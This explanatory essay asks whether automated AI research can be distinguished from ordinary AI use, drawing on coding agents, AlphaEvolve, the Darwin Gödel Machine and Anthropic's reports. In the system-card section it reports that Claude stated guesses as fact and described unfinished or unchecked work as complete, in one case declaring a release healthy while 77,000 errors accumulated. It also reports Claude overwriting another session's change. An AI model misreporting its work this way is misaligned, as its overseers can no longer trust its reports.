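# Whether automated AI research can be told apart from ordinary AI use

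## What AI research automation is, and the argument that it cannot be singled out

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that goes into making new or better AI systems, from writing training code to choosing experiments. Definitions vary in scope. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that accelerates work on AI capabilities, even the design of better chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also counts research on making AI systems safe and secure.

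AI research automation is already routine at the companies that build the leading models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the codebase. Much of this work is done by coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little prompting. Customers use the same agents for payroll systems, web shops and games.

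Toner and colleagues warn that people may understand and control less of AI research as AI does more of it, and that faster progress would leave everyone less time to react. Anyone who wants to monitor, license or forbid AI research automation must first define it in a way that excludes ordinary uses of AI, such as running payroll, and on one view nobody can do this.

### How developers make a frontier model

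A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Staff first collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and increasingly have existing models write extra material. The next stage is pretraining, in which training software adjusts a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The software feeds the network fragments of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of fragments, using thousands of chips, the model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

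Post-training turns that model into a usable assistant. Staff train it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. All of this depends on training infrastructure, the software that spreads one calculation over many machines, restarts it after a crash and keeps the chips busy. Throughout, staff also evaluate models, testing them for skill and for dangerous behaviour.

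Before a company commits to a large training run, its researchers try out ideas on small models, and someone has to choose which ideas should get computing power. Toner and colleagues assign that choice to research scientists, who also frame hypotheses and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the experiment code, fix bugs, build simulation environments and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap, and so do the stages of research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, catalogues more than sixty tasks at frontier developers. It does not sort them by stage, because a task such as writing experiment code would recur in several stages and other tasks would fit none of them well.

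A coding agent can work at any of these points. It receives an instruction, reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. An employee of a frontier developer told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments.

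Agents also run experiments. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, as Anthropic notes, so it does not measure how much faster real training becomes. In another project, agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring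 rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own product, but they give a fair idea of the range of the work.

### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the interest in AI research automation comes from the older idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The early computer scientist I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the vocabulary from Good to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor without people, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds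 up and the gains compound. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, so no single system has to rewrite its own code.

The feedback matters because AI could add far more researchers than the field has now. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the number of people working on frontier AI research in the thousands, and says developers could run copies of an AI researcher equivalent to millions more. Whether the gains would compound is a separate question, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses as a reproduction number, R_AI, much like the one epidemiologists use. When R_AI is above 1, a gain in research ability yields enough further research to outweigh the rising difficulty of progress, so gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. When it is below 1, AI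 still speeds up research, but the gains do not amplify in this way.

AI research automation can therefore be extensive while recursive self-improvement in Clark's maximalist sense remains absent. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. The distinction matters for anyone writing a rule, because an inspector who looks at one agent's session can observe the work but not R_AI, which describes a whole research effort over several generations of models.

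### Two boundaries

People discussing automated AI research often conflate two distinctions. AI research differs from other software work in its purpose and in what it changes, while automated work differs from AI-assisted work in how much of the job a person still does.

Work can be automated without being AI research, and AI research can be done with little automation. A bank may leave an agent to move an old payroll system to new servers overnight with nobody watching, which is highly automated but isn't AI research. A scientist at a frontier developer may work out a new training method on paper and ask a chatbot only to check the algebra, which is AI research with hardly any automation. A rule against AI research automation needs to draw the right boundaries around both what counts as AI research and what counts as automation.

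Even specialists have trouble separating automation from assistance. Toner and colleagues chose not to distinguish cleanly between AI that augments researchers and AI that replaces them in part of the process, since real projects mix the two. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a working group in October 2026 that set out to list conditions for proceeding with recursive self-improvement and soon found that its members meant different things by the term. Does it apply if people still carry out some of the steps? What if they only supply hardware and approve proposals? Conitzer remarks that if the term is read loosely enough to allow such human involvement, recursive self-improvement already seems to be happening.

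### The inseparability argument

The case against singling out AI research automation runs in six steps.

1. A control on AI research automation needs a mark, an observable feature that someone can check.
2. The tasks supply no mark, because they are the tasks of ordinary software work.
3. The product supplies no mark, because the work leaves nothing distinctive behind.
4. Requests, users and purposes supply no mark, because they are mixed or hidden.
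5. The degree of automation supplies no mark, because it is continuous.
6. Therefore any control either misses its target or catches much legitimate use.

The first premise is close to a truism, but it matters. "Research that brings dangerous AI nearer" may describe exactly what a legislator fears, but it is useless to a company that must decide within a second whether to answer a request, or to an auditor with a folder of logs. The debugging and optimisation described above clearly support the second premise, though participants at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether AI's role in research is just a mundane extension of existing software tools. To support the third, an advocate can point to outputs such as a corrected script, a cleaned dataset or a faster routine. Anthropic adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose.

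On the fourth premise, a request to find a memory leak usually gives little indication of what the program will be used for, and a user who expects a refusal can leave the purpose out. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when it tried to stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for frontier model development. As for continuity, Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. It calls these ratings quite subjective. A project can move up the scale week by week without any event that an outsider would notice.

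The argument rules out candidate marks one at a time, so an opponent could answer it by proposing a mark that it omits. A more promising reply is to combine marks. A task that is no evidence by itself may be good evidence when considered with the user's identity and the number of chips in use. The conclusion does not follow unless such combinations fail too. It also depends on "much", which has no fixed value.

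### Two kinds of error and three senses of "separable"

A rule is over-inclusive if it covers activities its makers did not mean to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses activities they meant to cover. A ban on using AI to write any machine-learning code would be over-inclusive, since it would stop a hospital from using AI to improve a program that reads X-rays. A ban only on AI systems designing their entire successors would be under-inclusive, and would currently apply to no publicly disclosed case.

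When AI research automation is rare, a classifier (a program that sorts requests into categories) can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 coding sessions are AI research automation, and that a classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. It would flag 999 legitimate sessions along with the 95, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Stricter criteria for a flag would reduce these mistakes but usually miss more of the research. The amount of error that is tolerable depends on the control, since a wrongly flagged user may barely notice having to file a short report but can lose a day's work to a refusal.

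The claim that AI research automation is inseparable from ordinary AI use may mean that the two do not differ in kind, that nobody can detect the difference in practice, or that nobody can define it in a rule. One of these can be true when another is false. A lie differs in kind from an honest mistake, but a listener may be unable to tell which they heard because the words can be identical. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour does not differ in kind from driving at 49, but a legislature can set a limit of 50 and a camera can enforce it. The law can define insider trading, but the purchase itself looks like any other purchase of shares, so investigators have to find out who bought and what the buyer knew.

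The premises about tasks and continuity mainly concern whether AI research differs in kind from ordinary AI use, and those about products, requests, users and purposes mainly concern whether it can be detected. The conclusion is about whether a rule can single it out. A reader can accept that AI research is ordinary programming with an unusual purpose and still doubt the conclusion, because a rule needs only a mark, or a combination of marks, that identifies AI research with errors small enough for the control in question.

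### Five users

To illustrate the problem, five hypothetical users might each ask an agent, in the same words, to find out why a job runs slowly and fix it.

- User A is a programmer at a bank. Her agent repairs a data pipeline, the chain of programs that moves and cleans transaction records. Frontier developers have pipelines as well, and new data scientists at Anthropic use the company's coding agent to learn how theirs fit together.
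- User B is a doctoral student whose agent tunes a small model: it changes a setting, retrains, compares the scores and repeats. This no longer takes much expertise. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, had an AI train a small language model from scratch with a single general prompt and then asked it to improve the result, which it did with some apparent success, though the model stayed poor.
- User C maintains an open-source library, free code that anyone may copy. His agent speeds up routines that run on graphics chips, and frontier developers run those routines too. C need not know this. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists such chip-level programming among the parts of AI research and development where agents are already in extensive use.
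- User D is a start-up with an agent that handles customer complaints. After each failure the agent rewrites its own prompts and tools, the layer of software around a model that engineers call a harness, while the model underneath stays the same. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, include changes of this sort among the ways in which AI systems take part in their own improvement.
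- User E is a frontier developer whose agents propose training experiments, run them and judge the results, with staff who set the overall direction. The scale of such an operation can be large: Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

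## Whether the work differs from ordinary software work

The second premise of the inseparability argument is that the tasks of AI research are the same as those of ordinary software work. Testing this premise requires a detailed list of AI research tasks. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each, but it is too coarse for this purpose. Its nearest entry to a researcher at a frontier developer is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which almost everyone who programs for a living does. Epoch AI compiled its more detailed list in June 2026 to fill this gap.

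### Epoch AI's task list

The list has six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category contains subcategories, and those contain the tasks. Run, for example, covers watching training and evaluation runs and rescuing any that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and busy, and keeping the finished model available to its users. Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it. Between 0, for no use of AI, and 5, for full autonomy, the scale has four steps:

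- 1, marginal: AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives the work and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces.
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.

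A bank could rate its payroll work on the same scale. The ratings are three authors' estimates, and Epoch AI notes that posts in this newsletter represent only their authors' views. The authors split a task in two when they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. That criterion is useful for forecasting, but it does not show which tasks other programmers also do.

For an older study, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and recorded their daily work in concrete terms. Tasks from the two sources fall into three groups according to where else people do them, though this grouping appears in neither source.

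| Found in any software firm | Found in any machine-learning team | Found almost only at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an error, finding its cause and changing the code | Writing code for an experiment | Keeping very large clusters of chips healthy and busy |
| Keeping a live service stable | Creating or improving a dataset | Organising training across such a cluster |
| Making a program use less time or memory | Monitoring a training run | Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe for a leading model |
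| Writing a memo on the main findings | Choosing the next experiment and interpreting its results | Dividing computing power among research projects at that scale |

Engineers at any company with a busy website would recognize the work in the first column. User B, the doctoral student with the small model, does everything in the second. Even the third column is less distinctive than it looks, because cloud companies also keep huge clusters running, and a start-up that adapts a free model has to decide which training recipe deserves a bigger run. The frontier developer differs in the size of its cluster and its run. A rule could use size to identify a frontier developer's work, but size is a fact about the setting, and an agent fixing a network fault may not see it.

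A rule that named tasks from the list would cover too much from the start, and it could later miss some AI research as well. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems may make progress by routes that do not resemble human research at all, and a list drawn from today's jobs would not include them.

### Four sessions at Anthropic

Records of real sessions give a better idea of how these tasks combine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety and performance report released with them in June, describes four sessions in which staff used a nearly final version of the model. Anthropic sorted internal transcripts into research, research engineering, pure engineering and work outside research and development. It then picked examples of the first three kinds that scored near the median for value and impact, so they should be typical.

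In one research session, a scientist who studies the internal workings of neural networks wanted to steer a model, that is, to alter its internal activity in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Claude read the existing code, answered conceptual questions, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. It also found that an outdated access key had broken the grading program. The other session tested how well models could write long fiction in a user's own prose style. Claude located the code from earlier sessions, renewed an access token, installed a missing PDF program and ran the test on four versions of a model.

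In the research engineering session, a safety engineer asked Claude to run a script that translated test prompts into six languages. Claude traced a failure to an access key that no longer worked, finished the translation, updated the documentation and answered review comments. It also overwrote a change that another Claude session had made. In the pure engineering session, Claude made two search tools optional in a kit for building agents, wrote tests and worked around a connection problem to submit the change.

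Single steps from these sessions would be hard to match to their labels. In three of the four, for example, Claude had to deal with a dead or stale credential, which is also a problem in ordinary software work. The whole sessions are easier to tell apart, because an ordinary project such as a payroll system doesn't involve steering a neural network or comparing four versions of an unreleased model. The second premise is therefore much stronger for a single step than for a complete assignment. Anthropic could evidently sort complete transcripts, but it gives no error rate, and it already knew that every user was on its staff. Its research label is also broad. It covers tests of fiction writing, which are research on AI but fairly far from the kind that worries legislators.

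Anthropic also treats research and engineering as overlapping when it describes the model's failings. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, it found 41 cases in which Claude stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which Claude reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In one case, Claude declared a software release healthy after looking for one kind of error, while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated. Anthropic considers such cases a significant reason to think that the model cannot replace its researchers, and says it chose engineering examples because large portions of AI research rely on engineering.

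Many researchers expect AI to progress gradually from coding well to doing AI research well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a progression in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. A scientist at a frontier developer said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The sample is not representative, because only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, and the interviewers found many of them through personal contacts or earlier writing on the subject.

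### What a share of code shows

The most quoted figure for AI research automation is Anthropic's 80%, which is the share of lines merged into its production codebase that the company can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

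The share shows that staff have largely stopped typing code themselves, but it is weak evidence about research. Production code includes the company's products as well as its training software, so a firm that sold only accounting software could report the same 80%. The share also counts only merged code, which leaves out much of the throwaway code researchers write to try out ideas. The most important research decisions involve little or no code. If a scientist decides to test a new way of filtering data and Claude writes all 2,000 lines of code for the test, Claude's share is 100%, although the idea came from the scientist. Owen's interviewees said that choosing a research direction took relatively little of their time but was crucial to whether a project made progress.

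Anthropic's other measurements show that code output can grow much faster than research progress. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat too high. Yet in June the system card put the effect on the overall pace of the company's AI progress at well under a doubling. Anthropic said the speed-up was concentrated in engineering execution, not research judgement.

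Success rates by difficulty are more relevant to the question, because they separate simple work from hard work. Anthropic sorts coding sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks and open-ended problems. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

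"Open-ended" here means only that a problem has no clear specification and the engineer does not know what the answer will look like. Anthropic's example is the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew the cause, but the engineers could tell they had solved the problem when the crashes stopped. Deciding which of five ideas deserves a month of computing power is harder in another way, because there is no comparable sign that someone has picked the right one.

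### Choosing problems and judging results

The case for a difference in kind is that a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would settle it and when to give up on an approach, while a programmer usually has a specification, or at least a customer who knows whether the program does the job. Research code can run without errors and still produce a worthless finding. Owen's eight interviewees disagreed about the pace of automation, but all expected it to concentrate on coding and debugging for the next five years, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

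Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model of spreadsheet-like tables was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for such a conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results. The answers were not yet on the web, so the agent could not look them up, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

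Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits, its own machine and web access. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and prepared complete manuscripts. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found and fixed the fault. People had to fix one bug in the agent software, and they later extended the deadline and asked for more readable prose. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

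The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model. When none worked, it concluded that no such signal existed, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

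More feedback did not help. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never rethought the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

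Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the manuscripts and had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harsher, though the scores were so low that this is unlikely to have changed the result. Stronger models have appeared since, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on the organisation's own work tasks, in which none met the standard it expects of employees. The shortfall was therefore probably not specific to Opus 4.8, though Epoch AI's staff study AI and do not build frontier models. A more serious limit, which Kirgis and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a well-defined score.

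### Whether judgement is special to AI research

The experiment supports a difference between research and engineering, but it does not show that AI research differs from ordinary AI use, because people in other fields need the same judgement. According to the system card, experts who tested Mythos 5 on biological problems found that it reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely proposed anything they considered new. It also tended to extend whatever framing the user supplied, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. The two rejected papers had much the same faults. Software firms need judgement too. Anthropic describes its own engineers as progressing from fixing a broken button, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what the team should build next quarter.

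A rule that defined AI research automation as AI exercising research judgement would therefore apply to a drug company whose agent chose the next compound to test. If the rule also required the judgement to concern AI, it would distinguish AI research by its subject rather than by the kind of work involved. It would still miss most of what agents now do for frontier developers, which is largely engineering. A rule that described those engineering tasks would also cover User A's agent repairing the bank's data pipeline.

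Judgement may not remain exclusive to humans either. Anthropic searched real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

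Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so these figures do not show that the model has better judgement than its researchers. In a second set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Many of the problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing, were also closer to debugging than to choosing a research programme. The improvement between models is better evidence than the absolute scores, and suggests that at least the small decisions within a project can increasingly be automated.

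Anthropic also doubts that the larger decisions matter as much as people suppose. It argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, engineering agents could speed up AI research a great deal while people keep making the few decisions that require taste. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic also estimated that the overall pace of progress had not doubled, which suggests that something other than writing code was still holding it back.

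### Two readings of the same practice

The experts at the Georgetown workshop did not dispute that frontier developers were using their own models heavily, but they disagreed about how significant this was. According to Toner and colleagues, some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see something as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to digital spreadsheets. The comparison with programming languages is a good one because programmers have long used each generation of those tools to build the next without setting off an intelligence explosion.

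Which reading is right depends on what happens as the automated share grows. The workshop report sets out several possibilities. In two of them, automation spreads widely and the gains either compound or fade. A third follows Amdahl's law, a principle from computing under which the steps that are not sped up limit the pace of the whole process. If agents write all the code but cannot devise research programmes, the pace of progress will depend on how quickly people can devise them. Finally, people may keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and so remain central even if research moves very fast.

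Toner and colleagues suggest evidence that would help to tell these possibilities apart. The share of computing power that a company gives to experiments designed by AI shows how far managers trust the agents' judgement with an expensive resource. A company that stopped hiring junior engineers and recruited more scientists would presumably expect to automate engineering soon and research later. Evidence that staff kept moving on to new tasks as agents took over old ones would support the last possibility. Researchers could also track how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, since a faster fall in that amount would suggest that research was speeding up.

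Benchmarks could add to this evidence, but the existing ones mostly test the easier skills. The report ranks the skills of AI research from engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. It identified no benchmarks for the top two levels. The companies hold most of the other evidence and publish it when they choose to.

Even full disclosure might not settle the dispute, because each side can explain results that seem to count against it. When a model fails at something simple, such as using a mouse, those who expect rapid progress can blame the surrounding software and predict that better tools will fix it. If agents take over more tasks, those who expect a plateau can reply that these were the easiest to specify and check. Optimists about automation can likewise attribute the rejection of the two papers to an older model or poor agent software,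 while sceptics can say that engineering was always going to be the easier part. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with stronger models and better software, which would at least test the optimists' explanation.

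## Whether the work leaves a recognizable product

Someone who cannot identify AI research from an agent's tasks might still identify it from what the agent produces. The third premise of the inseparability argument is that they can't. AI research produces code, experimental results, methods or insights, and eventually trained models. A product is a useful sign only if the people enforcing a rule on AI research can see it early enough to act. If the rule is aimed at automation, they also need evidence that AI did the work.

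### Code and experimental results

A developer's staff can read code as soon as an agent writes it. The company that supplies the agent can usually read it too, because the agent sends the relevant files to the model. Almost nobody else can, since frontier developers keep their training software secret. People with access can often tell what the code is for. A program that compares a network's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the network to reduce the error is clearly training it. But a hospital's program for training a network to read X-rays contains the same steps, and the size of the training run often depends on a setting in another file.

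Establishing who wrote the code is harder. Anthropic can estimate Claude's share of its merged code only because its systems track which lines came from Claude, and Anthropic admits that this tracking has gaps. An inspector who received the files without those records would have little evidence of who wrote them.

Experimental results are figures such as a small model's error after a day of training. The staff who ordered the experiment see them within hours or days. Outsiders see only what the company publishes, often much later. The company may never publish the failures, although knowing what fails is valuable. A score of 71% looks the same whether a scientist or an agent ran the test. A full write-up might contain more clues, but agents can also produce write-ups, such as the two manuscripts that Kirgis and colleagues had graded.

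### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how varied the products of a single system can be. A user gives it a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate solution. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, and a database keeps the promising versions as material for further changes. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to data centres, mathematics and the training of Gemini.

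The data-centre problem was to decide which machine should run each incoming job. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take more work even if its processor is half idle, so poor placements waste capacity. AlphaEvolve found a rule for ranking the machines that are able to run a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

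−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score gives the machine a higher priority. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, because the last two terms penalize lopsided use. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's whole fleet, equivalent to 7,000 machines in every million. The team tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen and measured the effect again after deployment. The figure is therefore fairly solid, though only Google can repeat the measurement.

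This product is an insight that fits in a few lines, which an engineer could memorize. The exact formula suits Google's mix of jobs, but any data centre can try to avoid lopsided placements. A reader couldn't tell from the formula that an AI system found it, or how much people contributed. Nor could they tell that it has anything to do with AI, since the machines it frees can serve email as well as train models. *AlphaEvolve* credits the system with working out how to solve a problem that people have defined, but defining the problem can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the agent for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

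The Gemini result is closer to what a legislator would have in mind. Training depends on kernels, small programs that carry out basic calculations on specialized chips. One important kernel multiplies matrices (large grids of numbers) by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

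The two figures are compatible. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall implies that the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. The 1% saving would shorten a 100-day run by one day, which is valuable to Google but far from an intelligence explosion. The labour saving was larger, because the optimization took days instead of several months. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is also a small but real case of a model family speeding up its own training.

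In mathematics, AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 problems, matching the best known answer in about 75% of them and improving on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's method of 1969 needs 49. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they do not extend to larger matrices in the same way. Anyone can check these mathematical results by doing the calculation, but they have less to do with AI research than the gains in data centres and training, for which outsiders must rely on Google's own account.

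The evidence on chip design is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. Even this change could count as AI research under the definition Toner and colleagues use, because it concerns better chips.

### The same loop at other companies

In the year after its announcement, AlphaEvolve became both a more regular part of AI research and a more ordinary product. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now uses it routinely in designing its next AI chips, and that it has cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and redundant writing of data by Google's Spanner database by 20%. Google Cloud put the agent on general sale in July 2026, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) describe early customers' results in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve,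 now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4%, and Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain software, cut the running time of forecasting algorithms by more than 90% on its test data. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The customers' percentages deserve some caution because they come from a sales announcement, but the uses are clearly varied.

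Klarna's result is difficult to classify. A faster training pipeline is the same kind of product as Google's improved kernel, and the reported gain was far larger. But Klarna's model serves a payments business, so if ordinary AI use is defined by purpose, the work is probably ordinary use. A rule that counted every speed-up of training code as automated AI research would include Klarna's work. Restricting the rule to large percentage gains would still include it, but would exclude Google's 1% saving.

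Anthropic's recurring task of speeding up a small model's training code raises the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic puts more weight on the comparison between the models than on either speed-up, since both started from the same code. Mythos Preview's program ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's.

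The task produces a program that does the same job in less time, which is what performance engineers have always produced. Kinaxis's forecasting software also fits that description. The two programs have different purposes, and someone who reads all of the code can see that one of them trains a neural network. Kernels may lack even this clue. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes applying the agent to code that computes on encrypted data and runs on the type of chip Google uses to train Gemini.

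AlphaEvolve's method has also spread. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve's release. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Anyone who has read a description of such a method can try to rebuild it, so controls introduced after publication can do little to contain it.

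### Whether a better harness is a better AI

Some improvements leave the trained model unchanged. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the underlying model stays fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the agent tests its changes instead.

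The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system selected an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent examined the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Versions that scored worse than their parents were kept too, because some of them later led to better agents.

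The agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were mundane. The evolved agent could view selected lines of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. When the team replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% on SWE-bench, no better than before, and the evolved one scored 59.5%. Models have since saturated SWE-bench, according to Anthropic, so the same features would probably add less today.

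Whether the result was a better AI depends on what the rule is meant to control. Nothing inside the model changed, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining it to future work. But the complete system could solve more than twice as many problems, and the complete system is what people use. A rule about what AI can do ought to count the harness, since it would otherwise leave out a gain of 30 percentage points. The harness is ordinary code, however, and User D, the start-up whose complaints agent rewrites its own prompts and tools, also produces code of this kind. Counting every better harness as AI research would cover many businesses like User D.

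Some other systems give an inspector even less to examine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that procedure was partly fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task, and its improved version may last no longer than that task.

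### Safety research from the same process

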